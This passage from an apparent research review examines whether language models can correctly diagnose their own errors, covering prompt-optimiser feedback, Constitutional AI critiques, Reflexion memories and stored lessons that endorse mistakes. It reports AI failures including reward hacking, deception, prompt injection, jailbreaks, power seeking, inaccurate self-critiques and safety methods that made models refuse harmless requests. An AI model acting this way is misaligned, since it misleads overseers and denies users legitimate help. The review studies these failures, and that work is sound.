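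That complaint made up 12% of the feedback on the invented errors, 20% on Llama's real errors and 22.7% on GPT-3.5's. The distributions are similar, as Ma and colleagues write, but the difference between 12% and 20% suggests the real errors had some influence. The grouping also covers only one task, the one where real errors led to slightly better prompts.

GPT-4 also repeated itself. From the second step on, more than half of its feedback raised a problem already raised in feedback on the same prompt or its predecessors. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was guessing from its general knowledge of the tasks. But they allow that some of the repeated complaints were correct and that the rewritten prompt had failed to solve the problem. For example, if the target model ignores an instruction to count "a" as one, it will keep making the same mistake, so correct feedback will repeat the same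 complaint.

This alternative explains the repetition better than it explains the results with invented errors. Feedback on an invented error cannot describe its cause, yet it led to prompts nearly as good as those based on real errors. The optimiser was told to explain a list of wrong answers, and general advice about the task would satisfy that instruction whatever the list contained.

Some of the feedback was still useful. Ma and colleagues took the prompts from the first and second rounds of feedback and searched for better wordings of each. On most tasks, the best of these beat the best rewording of the original prompts, so the feedback had added something that rewording alone did not. The study doesn't show whether it added a correct diagnosis or sound general advice.

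The experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge, because GPT-4 was diagnosing other models and had no access to their internal states. It also had the correct answers, which should have made the task easier.

### Later results with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with invented errors using models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer experiments test parts of the same question.

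In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied the examples that a prompt optimiser reads. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and wrote the new prompts, so the failures it read were its own. Accuracy across five datasets rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points when it saw only failures, compared with 1.4 points when it saw no examples.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model learned from its errors, because the comparison was uneven. When the model was shown failures, the procedure tested each new prompt on three examples before going further. The basic version without examples skipped that check. Zhou and Cheng also ran a version in which the model wrote prompts without seeing examples and the prompts were then tested in the same way.

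| Dataset | Original prompt | Failures shown | No examples | No examples, with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0% | 67.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.7% | 70.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 65.3% | 62.2% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| HotpotQA | 37.6% | 36.9% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.0% | 32.3% | 29.5% | 36.5% |

With testing, prompts written without examples gained 4.5 points on average, more than half the gain of prompts written after seeing failures. The advantage of seeing failures comes from LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, prompts written after seeing failures gained 1.5 points on average, while those written without examples gained 2.5.

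The gain of 33.7 points on LiveBench-Math is too large to dismiss, and the failures on that dataset evidently contained useful information, though it may have been simple. For example, the scoring counted answers that ran past a length limit as failures, and an optimiser could have detected cut-off answers without understanding any mathematics. The results come from one small model and one search per strategy, and no version of the procedure used invented errors for comparison.

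In *STEVE* (2026), one round of feedback on failed cases improved a prompt considerably, while a round on correctly answered cases lowered its accuracy, so the content of the examples mattered. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, because their invented errors still showed GPT-4 a wrong answer beside a right one. Perhaps an optimiser gives sensible advice whenever it is shown an apparent mistake, and reports faults that don't exist when it is shown none.

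Developers sometimes call such feedback a "textual gradient", after the gradient used in training to adjust a model's parameters and reduce its errors. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prompt optimization methods based on textual gradients often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain their behavior. Better prompts are therefore weak evidence that the feedback identified what was wrong.

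A small model can also give the same diagnosis for nearly all of its errors, as Qwen3-8B did when it named the answer's format as the cause. Even if the format was often at fault, a diagnosis that rarely changes cannot help a developer tell one failure from another.

For comparison, *TEC* (2026) analyses 2,946 reflections that people wrote after failed attempts to answer questions, each containing a diagnosis and a plan. People who diagnosed a format error planned to correct the format 57% of the time, and those who blamed an unreliable source planned to examine the material more deeply 44% of the time. People's plans varied to fit their diagnoses, but this doesn't show that the diagnoses were true.

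### Acting on the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, acting on it should remove the error. *ReflectEvo* reports that when a model's second attempt succeeded, its reflection had accurately identified the key causes of the error, while flawed reflections accompanied repeated errors. Differences in problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a model is more likely both to explain an easy problem well and to solve it on a second attempt.

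A successful repair can also follow a false diagnosis, as in the gift-bag problem, so the test needs a comparison. Let q₁ be the chance that a new attempt succeeds when the model acts on the diagnosis, and q₀ the chance when it acts on an equally detailed diagnosis of some other error. The evidence for the diagnosis lies in

q₁ − q₀.

Suppose a model solves 40% of its failed problems after acting on its own diagnoses, and 38% after acting on diagnoses of unrelated errors. Nearly all the benefit then comes from trying again or from general advice. Ma and colleagues measured something similar for prompts and found a difference close to zero on three tasks.

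Results were much better when GPT-4 had a narrower task. It had to identify the step at which the target model, Llama, failed and break that step into smaller ones, rather than list reasons for the errors. For example, when Llama was bad at adding up a list of numbers, GPT-4 told it to add them one at a time. Each prompt also included a worked demonstration of how to follow it. After two rounds, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 88.5% on object counting and from 61.0% to 89.0% on following directions.

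The starting prompts already had demonstrations, so demonstrations alone cannot explain the improvement. They were still necessary, because accuracy on object counting fell to 38.5% when the researchers removed them from the best prompts and told the model to follow the instructions strictly. The diagnosis in the example is concrete and probably correct, but smaller steps might help a model with weak arithmetic wherever they are placed. Running this version with invented errors would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right step.

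A diagnosis that fails this test may still be true, since models often fail to act on good explanations.

### Naming a stereotype after the fact

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked models to explain their mistakes after they had learned the right answers. Six models first had to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and state their confidence. The exam questions were "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The boy wrote formally and cautiously, while the man wrote about season tickets for ice hockey.

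In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the truth and asked the model what had led to its choices. A program counted the explanations that contained a word beginning with "stereotyp".

| Model | Correct matches without extra context | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
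| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and its explanations mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model's. In the passages Lee read, the word referred to the model's own reasoning, such as treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user, which suggests a set way of responding to correction. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgement, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

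The conclusion about quality depends on one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models mentioned stereotyping more often. This pattern is also hard to interpret, because Claude Fable 5 matched all three answers correctly in 33 of its 36 sessions without extra context, so it had few errors to explain. Some of its mentions may describe a stereotype it avoided rather than one that caused an error, and Lee acknowledges that counting a word cannot separate the two. The study also covers only three short texts on one topic, chosen because they run against expectations, and no people attempted the task for comparison.

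A larger gap in the argument is that DeepSeek's poor judgement beforehand does not show that its explanation afterwards was false. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek could not carry an explanation from one session to the next, and Lee does not claim that it failed to learn. Its explanation may well have been correct. Without extra context, it attributed the boy's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, which is what we would expect if it took formal writing as a sign of age. Lee explains the errors in the same way, so if Lee's account is right, DeepSeek's is broadly right too.

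Even a correct explanation would not show that DeepSeek had observed its own reasoning. When it gave the explanation, it had the three texts, its choices and the true ages, and an outsider with the same information could have suggested stereotyping.

Lee's other results provide a rough version of the removal test. In some sessions, Lee added a sentence asking the model to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, which addresses much the same fault as the stereotyping diagnosis. The sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either stereotyping did not cause DeepSeek's errors, or one sentence was not enough to stop it. Lee suggests a better test, in which the model learns who wrote each text, explains its errors and then sees the same texts in a new order within the same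 session. New texts would be better still, because the model could not rely on remembering who wrote what.

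## Diagnosing harmful replies, where there is no answer key

Most of the errors described so far had a correct answer to compare them with, but there is usually none for a harmful, biased or dishonest reply found through red-teaming. Many different replies would be acceptable, and people may disagree about whether the original was harmful. Researchers use substitutes such as written principles, human ratings or a model trained to predict those ratings. These can rank two replies, but they can also favour a bad repair, such as refusing every request, which prevents harmful advice but makes the model useless.

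The question "why?" also becomes ambiguous. Someone can explain why a reply is harmful without explaining why the model wrote it, but a rule meant to prevent similar replies depends on the second explanation.

### Three diagnoses of one bad reply

Suppose a bookshop's assistant should not spoil detective novels. A customer says they are writing a quiz about a novel and asks for the answer to "Who is the murderer?" The assistant names the murderer. This reply has at least three possible diagnoses, and each needs a different rule.

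| Diagnosis | Rule it calls for |
|---|---|
| The assistant had no rule about endings | Do not reveal an ending unless the customer has finished the book |
| It had that rule, but followed an instruction to answer every question fully | When the two instructions conflict, protect the ending |
| It had the rule, but did not recognise the quiz question as a request for the ending | Consider what the answer would reveal, whatever reason the customer gives for asking |

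A rule based on the wrong diagnosis would probably do little. Repeating a rule about endings doesn't help an assistant that already has one, and a rule about conflicts doesn't help if the assistant detects no conflict.

The reply alone does not show which diagnosis is right, but a few more questions could. A developer could put the rule about endings in the assistant's instructions, ask directly who the murderer is, and then repeat the quiz question. If the assistant names the murderer when asked directly, it is not applying the rule. If it declines the direct question but answers the quiz question, disguising the request as a quiz is the likely cause. If it declines both, but answers both once the developer removes the rule, the rule was probably missing from the original instructions. The developer would need to ask each question several times.

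Real cases are harder to diagnose because a model learns many of its rules in training, so a developer can't always look up whether it had a particular one. The reply also might not be an error at all, since the customer may have finished the book. Methods such as IterAlign, which respond to failures by adding principles, fit the first diagnosis best.

Anthropic's *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* describes a search for categories of user queries that reliably provoke bad replies. Such a category could help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. For instance, if the bookshop's assistant revealed endings only in quizzes and stories, a missing rule would be an unlikely explanation.

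Even a developer with full access to a model may not find the cause. In September 2026, after investigating harmful behaviour by its own models in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that it "could not identify a single root cause". It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models and hypothesised, with some supporting evidence, that changes in training were responsible.

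### Inaccurate critiques and better revisions

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise and revise its own harmful replies:

1. The model answered a red-teaming prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers asked it to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the reply without that content.
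4. They repeated the critique and revision until there were four of each, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time.

They then trained a model on the revised replies.

In the wifi example, the model criticized its reply because hacking invades privacy and may be illegal. This explains what is wrong with the reply, but not why the model gave it. A likely cause is that the model had been trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone. The critique does suggest that the model had relevant knowledge it had not applied. It is only weak evidence that the model could have noticed the problem unaided, because the request for a critique implied that there was harm to find.

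Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They don't report how often. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies, and the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

In the printed example, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery shop. The model gave some, criticised its reply for encouraging theft, and wrote a revision that advised against stealing and suggested food banks. In its second critique, it called this revision perfect. In its third, it recommended adding a statement that theft is illegal, although the reply already contained one. In its fourth, it wrote that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children. Nobody had mentioned children in the conversation,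 though the principle drawn for that round may have.

The model then removed the true statement that theft is illegal, which shows that a false critique can still influence a revision. The final reply was much better than the original, largely because the first revision had already fixed the main problem.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by having models revise their replies without writing critiques first. A separate model, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, scored both kinds of revision. According to the paper's main text, critiques improved scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The chart's caption says that revisions with critiques were always slightly better, and the list of contributions says simply that critiques improve harmlessness. Together, these statements suggest a real benefit for small models and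 a very small one for large models.

A large model could do without a critique because the revision request already told it to remove anything harmful. Small models may have needed the critique to identify what to remove, or they may have just benefited from the extra text. The experiment can't show whether accurate critiques helped more than inaccurate ones, because it only compared revisions made with a critique to revisions made without one. Giving the model a critique of a different harmful reply would have tested this.

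The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This is a weak reason if the critiques are often inaccurate, because they could mislead readers about why the model revised its reply.

Adding more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores either. If some harm remained mainly because rules were missing, the extra principles should have helped. But many of the 16 principles were similar, so this is only weak evidence against that diagnosis.

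### When feedback and reasoning interfere

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied how models use feedback when they revise biased or toxic text. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reported most of their detailed results for Mistral-7B.

One task used questions about social groups, each paired with a text that lacked the information needed to answer it. The question might be which of two people is forgetful, when the text mentions only that one is old and the other young. The correct answer is always "unknown", so this kind of bias does have an answer key. In the other task, the model continued a piece of text and a program scored the continuation for toxicity.

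To test whether the models represented the right reasons internally, the researchers used "warrants", statements that support the correct decision. For the bias questions, one kind of warrant gave the answer ("unknown") and another explained why the tempting answers were wrong. For the toxicity task, the warrant was a much less toxic continuation from the dataset.

They then compared the model's hidden states for each warrant with those for a piece of feedback or a chain of thought. If u and v are two hidden states, written as lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

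u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged this over the model's layers from the 15th onwards and called the result the activation of the warrant. It measures how closely the model's representation of a text resembles its representation of a good reason. It does not show that the model uses that reason.

The researchers told a stronger model to give feedback without answering the question itself. This feedback activated the warrants more than Mistral's own chain of thought did. But on questions about age, Mistral's reasoning activated them less with the feedback than without it. On the toxicity task, the feedback made almost no difference to the reasoning.

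Liu and colleagues also measured how much each text helped the model produce the desired answer. They divided the answer's negative log probability with the text by its negative log probability without the text, so a lower ratio means more help. The chain of thought had the lower ratio, and they interpret this as the model following its own reasoning over more useful feedback.

This interference had little effect on the answers to the bias questions. Across 11 categories of bias, adding a chain of thought to the feedback changed Mistral's accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction, although most scores were already close to 100%. The effect on toxicity was clearer. The average score fell from 0.053 to 0.022 after revision with feedback, but only to 0.029 when the model also used a chain of thought.

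Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot use feedback effectively seems too strong given their own results. Feedback beat a general instruction to avoid bias or toxicity on all 12 tasks. When they used the warrants as feedback in four categories of bias, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Explaining why the tempting answers were wrong worked about as well as giving the answer.

They also asked models to pick the less toxic of two of their own replies. Mistral picked correctly less often than it had reduced toxicity through revision, which suggests that it could repair replies without recognising which were better. However, the researchers chose the pairs at random from successive revisions. Average toxicity was already low, so the two replies in many pairs may have been almost equally toxic.

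### Searching for remedies by trial

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the whole task of reducing each of ten failures separately. (A different Chen led the work on *The Calibration Floor*.) The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods for small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
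|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it internally treats as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool outputs | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
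| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth to agree with a user | 26% |

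The gap is the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. For each failure, the researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. For most failures, the agents tried at least 150 methods.

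The agents did propose causes. Before training, each wrote a short paper explaining its method, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. In the paper for the best deception method, the agent argued that the model knew the relevant facts but that pressure, or a false statement in the prompt, changed what it reported. In terms of the bookshop example, the agent was describing a model that had the knowledge but didn't apply it.

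The best human proposal for the same failure gave nearly the same diagnosis and cited a direct test of it. In an earlier study of the same model, researchers transferred internal activity from an ordinary prompt to one that applied pressure, which raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%.

The agents did not have to run a test of this kind. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper, but the score depended only on the trained model's behaviour, so a method with a false explanation could win. The agents also relied heavily on published methods, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same one. The study is much better evidence that the agents can search for remedies than that they can identify causes.

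A further experiment shows how a remedy can succeed without addressing the general cause. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In the main experiment, which used several benchmarks, the leading method for every failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This makes it more likely that those methods changed something general, but it doesn't confirm the explanations in the papers.

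Agents could also raise a safety score by making the model refuse more. In a similar experiment with single jailbreak benchmarks, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, while accepted methods closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

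The people and the agents worked under very different conditions. People had up to eight hours to write each proposal but could not see a score and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while people submitted between one and seven proposals per failure. Taking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning attempt is. The researchers acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

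The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human proposal, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their early ideas were usually no better than the best human one. On deception, Anthropic reports that automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while human proposals averaged 20%. But it also reports that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference.

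The comparison shows that many scored attempts can beat a few untested proposals from experienced researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. The comparison doesn't show that the agents understood the failures better, or that they would beat people who could also run experiments.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, perhaps because the initial diagnosis matters little when agents can test many remedies and abandon those that fail. But both groups read the same research, so they may often have started with similar diagnoses.

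## How a wrong diagnosis becomes a wrong rule

Unlike the automated researchers, an agent that writes a lesson after a failure usually stores it without testing it, so a false explanation of one attempt can guide many later attempts.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi et al., 2026) illustrates this with an agent that handles travel bookings. The rules forbid using a travel certificate to pay for a booking change. The agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. If it follows this advice, it will attempt the same forbidden payment.

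### From one failure to a standing rule

The path from a failed attempt to a wrong rule usually looks like this:

1. An attempt fails, and the agent may learn only that it failed.
2. The agent writes a plausible account of the failure. "I took the steps in the wrong order" could explain almost any rejected payment.
3. The account loses its conditions. Something that held for one booking becomes advice about bookings in general.
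4. The agent stores the advice as a rule, often without the record that would let a later reader check it.
5. On a later task that looks similar, the agent retrieves the rule.
6. The agent follows the rule, and the result seems to confirm it.

A wrong rule can easily seem correct by chance. If the next customer happens to pay with a gift card, the payment goes through and the new order of steps appears to have worked. A rule can also stop the agent from collecting evidence against it, because an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails will never try it again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) cites a survey by Du that treats this as the central risk of stored reflections.

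A wrong diagnosis can produce a false rule, like the advice to reorder the steps and use the certificate again. It can also produce a rule that is true but irrelevant. Advice to confirm the customer's name before changing a booking is sound, but it would not have prevented the rejected payment. GPT-4's feedback on the errors that Ma and colleagues invented was probably often true but irrelevant too.

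A correct diagnosis can also produce a rule that is too broad. Suppose the agent correctly identifies the certificate as the problem and stores the rule "Do not accept travel certificates". If the company accepts them for new bookings, the agent will reject valid payments.

A developer needs a different check for each fault. The developer can catch a false rule by comparing it with the company's policy. An irrelevant rule passes that check, but the developer can ask whether following it would have changed the failed attempt. An overly broad rule passes this second check too, because refusing the certificate would have prevented the failure. The developer can find that fault only by trying the rule on a case outside the original conditions, such as a new booking.

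### Reflexion

Much of the research on stored lessons builds on *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An actor model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often just as a success or a failure. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes what went wrong and what to do instead. The method leaves the models' parameters unchanged and instead has the actor read the most recent reflections, usually one to three, before it tries the same task again.

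Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that useful reflection "requires a good understanding of where the model made mistakes". They list reliance on self-evaluation as a disadvantage of their method, but expect the method to improve as models do.

One of the main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent reflected if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of further attempts when it used reflections, but stopped improving after six or seven rounds without them.

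Some of this gain may not depend on diagnosis. When an object could be in many places, the agent can use its memory to search the ones it has not yet tried, even if it has no idea why it failed. Shinn and colleagues credit such searching with part of the steady improvement in later attempts.

Shinn and colleagues also tested reflection on HotpotQA questions, giving the agent the supporting text. Writing a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent its previous attempt, which is better evidence that the written explanation helped. They describe the agent as improving without access to the correct answer. That is true, but after every attempt it was told whether its answer matched the answer key.

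### The mug and the tomato

Dixit and colleagues checked whether the reflections in old Reflexion logs were accurate. The logs covered up to 15 attempts by GPT-3.5 at each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent had written at least one reflection in 50 of those tasks.

The researchers first measured how often the agent repeated itself. If M is the set of reflections r₀, r₁, … on one task, the reflection repetition rate is

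RRR = (number of rᵢ with i ≥ 1 that closely match some earlier rⱼ) / (|M| − 1).

Two reflections closely match if a text-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher out of 1. If an agent writes five reflections and the third and fifth closely match earlier ones, its repetition rate is 2/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if its repetition rate is at least 0.5, which was the case in 16 of the 50 tasks.

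The tasks with higher repetition rates also took more attempts (a rank correlation of 0.81). Part of this correlation comes from how the rate is defined, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has no earlier ones to repeat, while an agent on its tenth has nine. The rate also doesn't measure whether a lesson is correct, since it is 1 when the agent copies out a correct lesson each time and 0 when it keeps rewording a false one.

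Dixit and colleagues checked the accuracy of each reflection by looking for the name of the task's target object. In the 16 tasks with frozen memories, none of the 121 reflections contained it. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the real task before every attempt. The researchers call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence. They do not trace the tomato to a source, but it may have come from the worked examples of household tasks in the Reflexion prompt.

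The results for these 16 tasks are hard to reconcile. The paper lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each task with the original memories, but counts none of the tasks as solved. The listed attempts add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections. We would expect this if the agent had written one reflection after each failure and then succeeded. If so, one agent named the wrong object twice and completed the right task on its third attempt.

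The count of 0 out of 121 is less certain than it appears, because a mix-up between logs and tasks could produce this odd pattern. Dixit and colleagues took each target object from the name of the task's file, and they don't describe checking those names against the task descriptions in the logs. If the files and logs were in different orders, accurate reflections would look like confabulations. But some reflections had the right destination and only the wrong object, which looks more like real confusion.

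### Removing or replacing the reflections

A high repetition rate doesn't show that the reflections caused the failures, because the agent may repeat itself on tasks it can't do anyway. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks with an empty memory and up to ten attempts. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, compared with 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. The reflections probably did harm on these two tasks.

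The agent failed the other 14 tasks even without its reflections, so the researchers conclude that these tasks were beyond its abilities. But if the original logs record successes, the agent had already solved at least ten of the 14 within ten attempts while using its supposedly false memories. Either those memories contained something useful or the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way.

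The researchers also replaced most of the self-diagnosis with evidence that a program extracted from the log. The program looked for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating. It put these into the reflection prompt, and the model had to explain each failure in one sentence and write a new plan.

| Condition | Tasks solved, of 16 | Reflections that name the object | Mean repetition rate |
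|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, empty memory | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by a program | 3 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 2 | 142 of 142 (100%) | 0.53 |

The rise from 0% to 86% came with a new prompt that restated the task and asked the model to name the exact objects. A model could do that by copying, without understanding why it had failed. The number of solved tasks is a better measure, and it was only one higher than with an empty memory.

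The additional task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In its early attempts, the agent followed a search route that belonged to a different room. Once the prompt listed the action that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and completed the task. Better evidence plausibly led to a better plan here, but this is only one case.

With ordinary reflections, GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but solved no more tasks than GPT-3.5 did with no memory. It correctly identified the task but not why it had failed. It also made a new kind of error by including parts of its numbered plans in the commands it sent to the simulation. In one task this happened in nine attempts in a row, and the simulation answered each command with "Nothing happens".

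Dixit and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is feedback that contains only success or failure. They support this by comparing ALFWorld with online shopping, HotpotQA and programming, where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result. The comparison appears to mix two different measures. For HotpotQA, the paper reports frozen memories on 46% of questions and an average repetition rate of 0.059. These figures can't both be right under the paper's own definition, because if 46% of questions had a rate of at least 0.5, the average over all questions would be at least 0.23.

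The text explains the 46% as questions that the agent never answered correctly, and the 5.9% as how often it corrected a wrong answer. It then treats the repetition rates for ALFWorld (0.64) and shopping (0.83) as correction rates too, which reverses their meaning. The remaining result is that memories froze on 4 of 23 programming problems and 16 of 50 household tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With failed tests added to the reflection prompt for the four programming problems, the agent solved two of them, the same number as before.

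Many lessons in the shopping logs were true but useless. Of 218 reflections in frozen memories, 121 described the symptom, such as clicking on the wrong item, but did not identify which requirement the item failed to meet.

### The self-confirmation trap

An agent that makes an error during a task can also store a lesson that recommends or justifies that error. Zhu and colleagues call this the self-confirmation trap. The term doesn't cover an accurate record of a failed payment or a new mistake that appears only in the lesson.

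They measured how often this happened in retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed run. Three annotators compared each stored lesson with the task's record, without knowing which method had produced the lesson.

| Source of the lessons | Lessons that endorse an error |
|---|---|
| One run, with the same agent writing the lessons | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, a method in which a model judges whether one run succeeded and then draws lessons | 16% |
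| ReasoningBank with four runs by the same model to compare | 11% |
| EDV, the method of Zhu and colleagues | 5% |

Even with simple self-reflection, only one lesson in five endorsed an error, but that is a lot for a memory the agent consults repeatedly. The researchers don't report how many lessons they rated for each method, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are due to chance.

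EDV stands for "execute, distill, verify". Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model, which did not attempt the task, compares the four runs and proposes up to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and only lessons that both approve are stored in the agent's memory. None of the models sees the correct answer.

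Some false explanations are easier to reject by comparing runs than by looking at a single failed run. If one agent says its certificate was rejected because of the order of its steps, but another agent takes the same steps in the same order and successfully pays with a gift card, the order can't be the reason.

The researchers also tested the review separately on a fixed set of proposed lessons that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The percentages fit a set of 125 lessons, 25 of them incorrect. One reviewer alone would have let through 10 of the incorrect lessons and the other 8, while requiring both to approve let through only 3. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to approve about 25 × 0.40 × 0.32 = 3.2 incorrect lessons, so the two models seem to have made largely unrelated mistakes, at least on this small set. Requiring both to approve also rejected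 18 of the 100 correct lessons.

The review had a much smaller effect on performance. When the agent repeated the retail tasks that its lessons came from, it succeeded 82.2% of the time with no memory and 82.9% with lessons from simple self-reflection. EDV's lessons raised this to 87.1% without the review and 88.6% with it. Adding a similar review to ReasoningBank raised success only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Most of EDV's advantage over self-reflection therefore came from the several runs and the outside model that compared them.

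On new tasks in three service areas, lessons from simple self-reflection made almost no difference (76.5%, compared with 76.4% without memory), while EDV reached 85.1%. EDV used 1.85 times as many tokens as self-reflection to build its memory.

Zhu and colleagues also tested directly whether a false lesson changes behaviour. They chose new retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was a trap. They ran the tasks with the lesson, without it, and with a corrected version, keeping the other lessons the same.

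| Lesson in memory | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

This is the most direct evidence that a stored misdiagnosis can do harm on a later task. The model made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson reinforced an existing tendency. That could make a false lesson look reasonable to the model that wrote it. Each condition had 60 runs, but the paper doesn't report how many different tasks they covered, and the researchers chose cases where a trap had already come up.

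EDV's reviewers can still approve a false lesson, because they only read the existing records and never test the lesson in a new run. They also took part in the task, so they may share the misunderstanding that caused the error.

### Lessons from a chance failure

Some failures have no cause that a rule could address. *Lessons from Luck* reports an experiment on 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that cost the same. Over several hundred recorded runs, one tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent sensibly chose the more reliable tool, which then failed because of a temporary fault.

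A model wrote a lesson from this run, using ReasoningBank's instructions for failures. A new session of the same model then received the complete record, the latest result and the lesson, and chose which tool to call first in the next run.

One failure should hardly affect the choice between two tools. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%), while the other tool's success rate was 60.4%. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate to 202 of 241 (83.8%).

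With the lesson in memory, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average. That fell to 0.4% both when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and when the lesson was written after the better tool had succeeded. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading its own lesson about the failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some switches were not clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the record included no statement that failures were independent of one another, so a model could reasonably suspect that the fault was still there. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and about 4 points in the half that included the statement.

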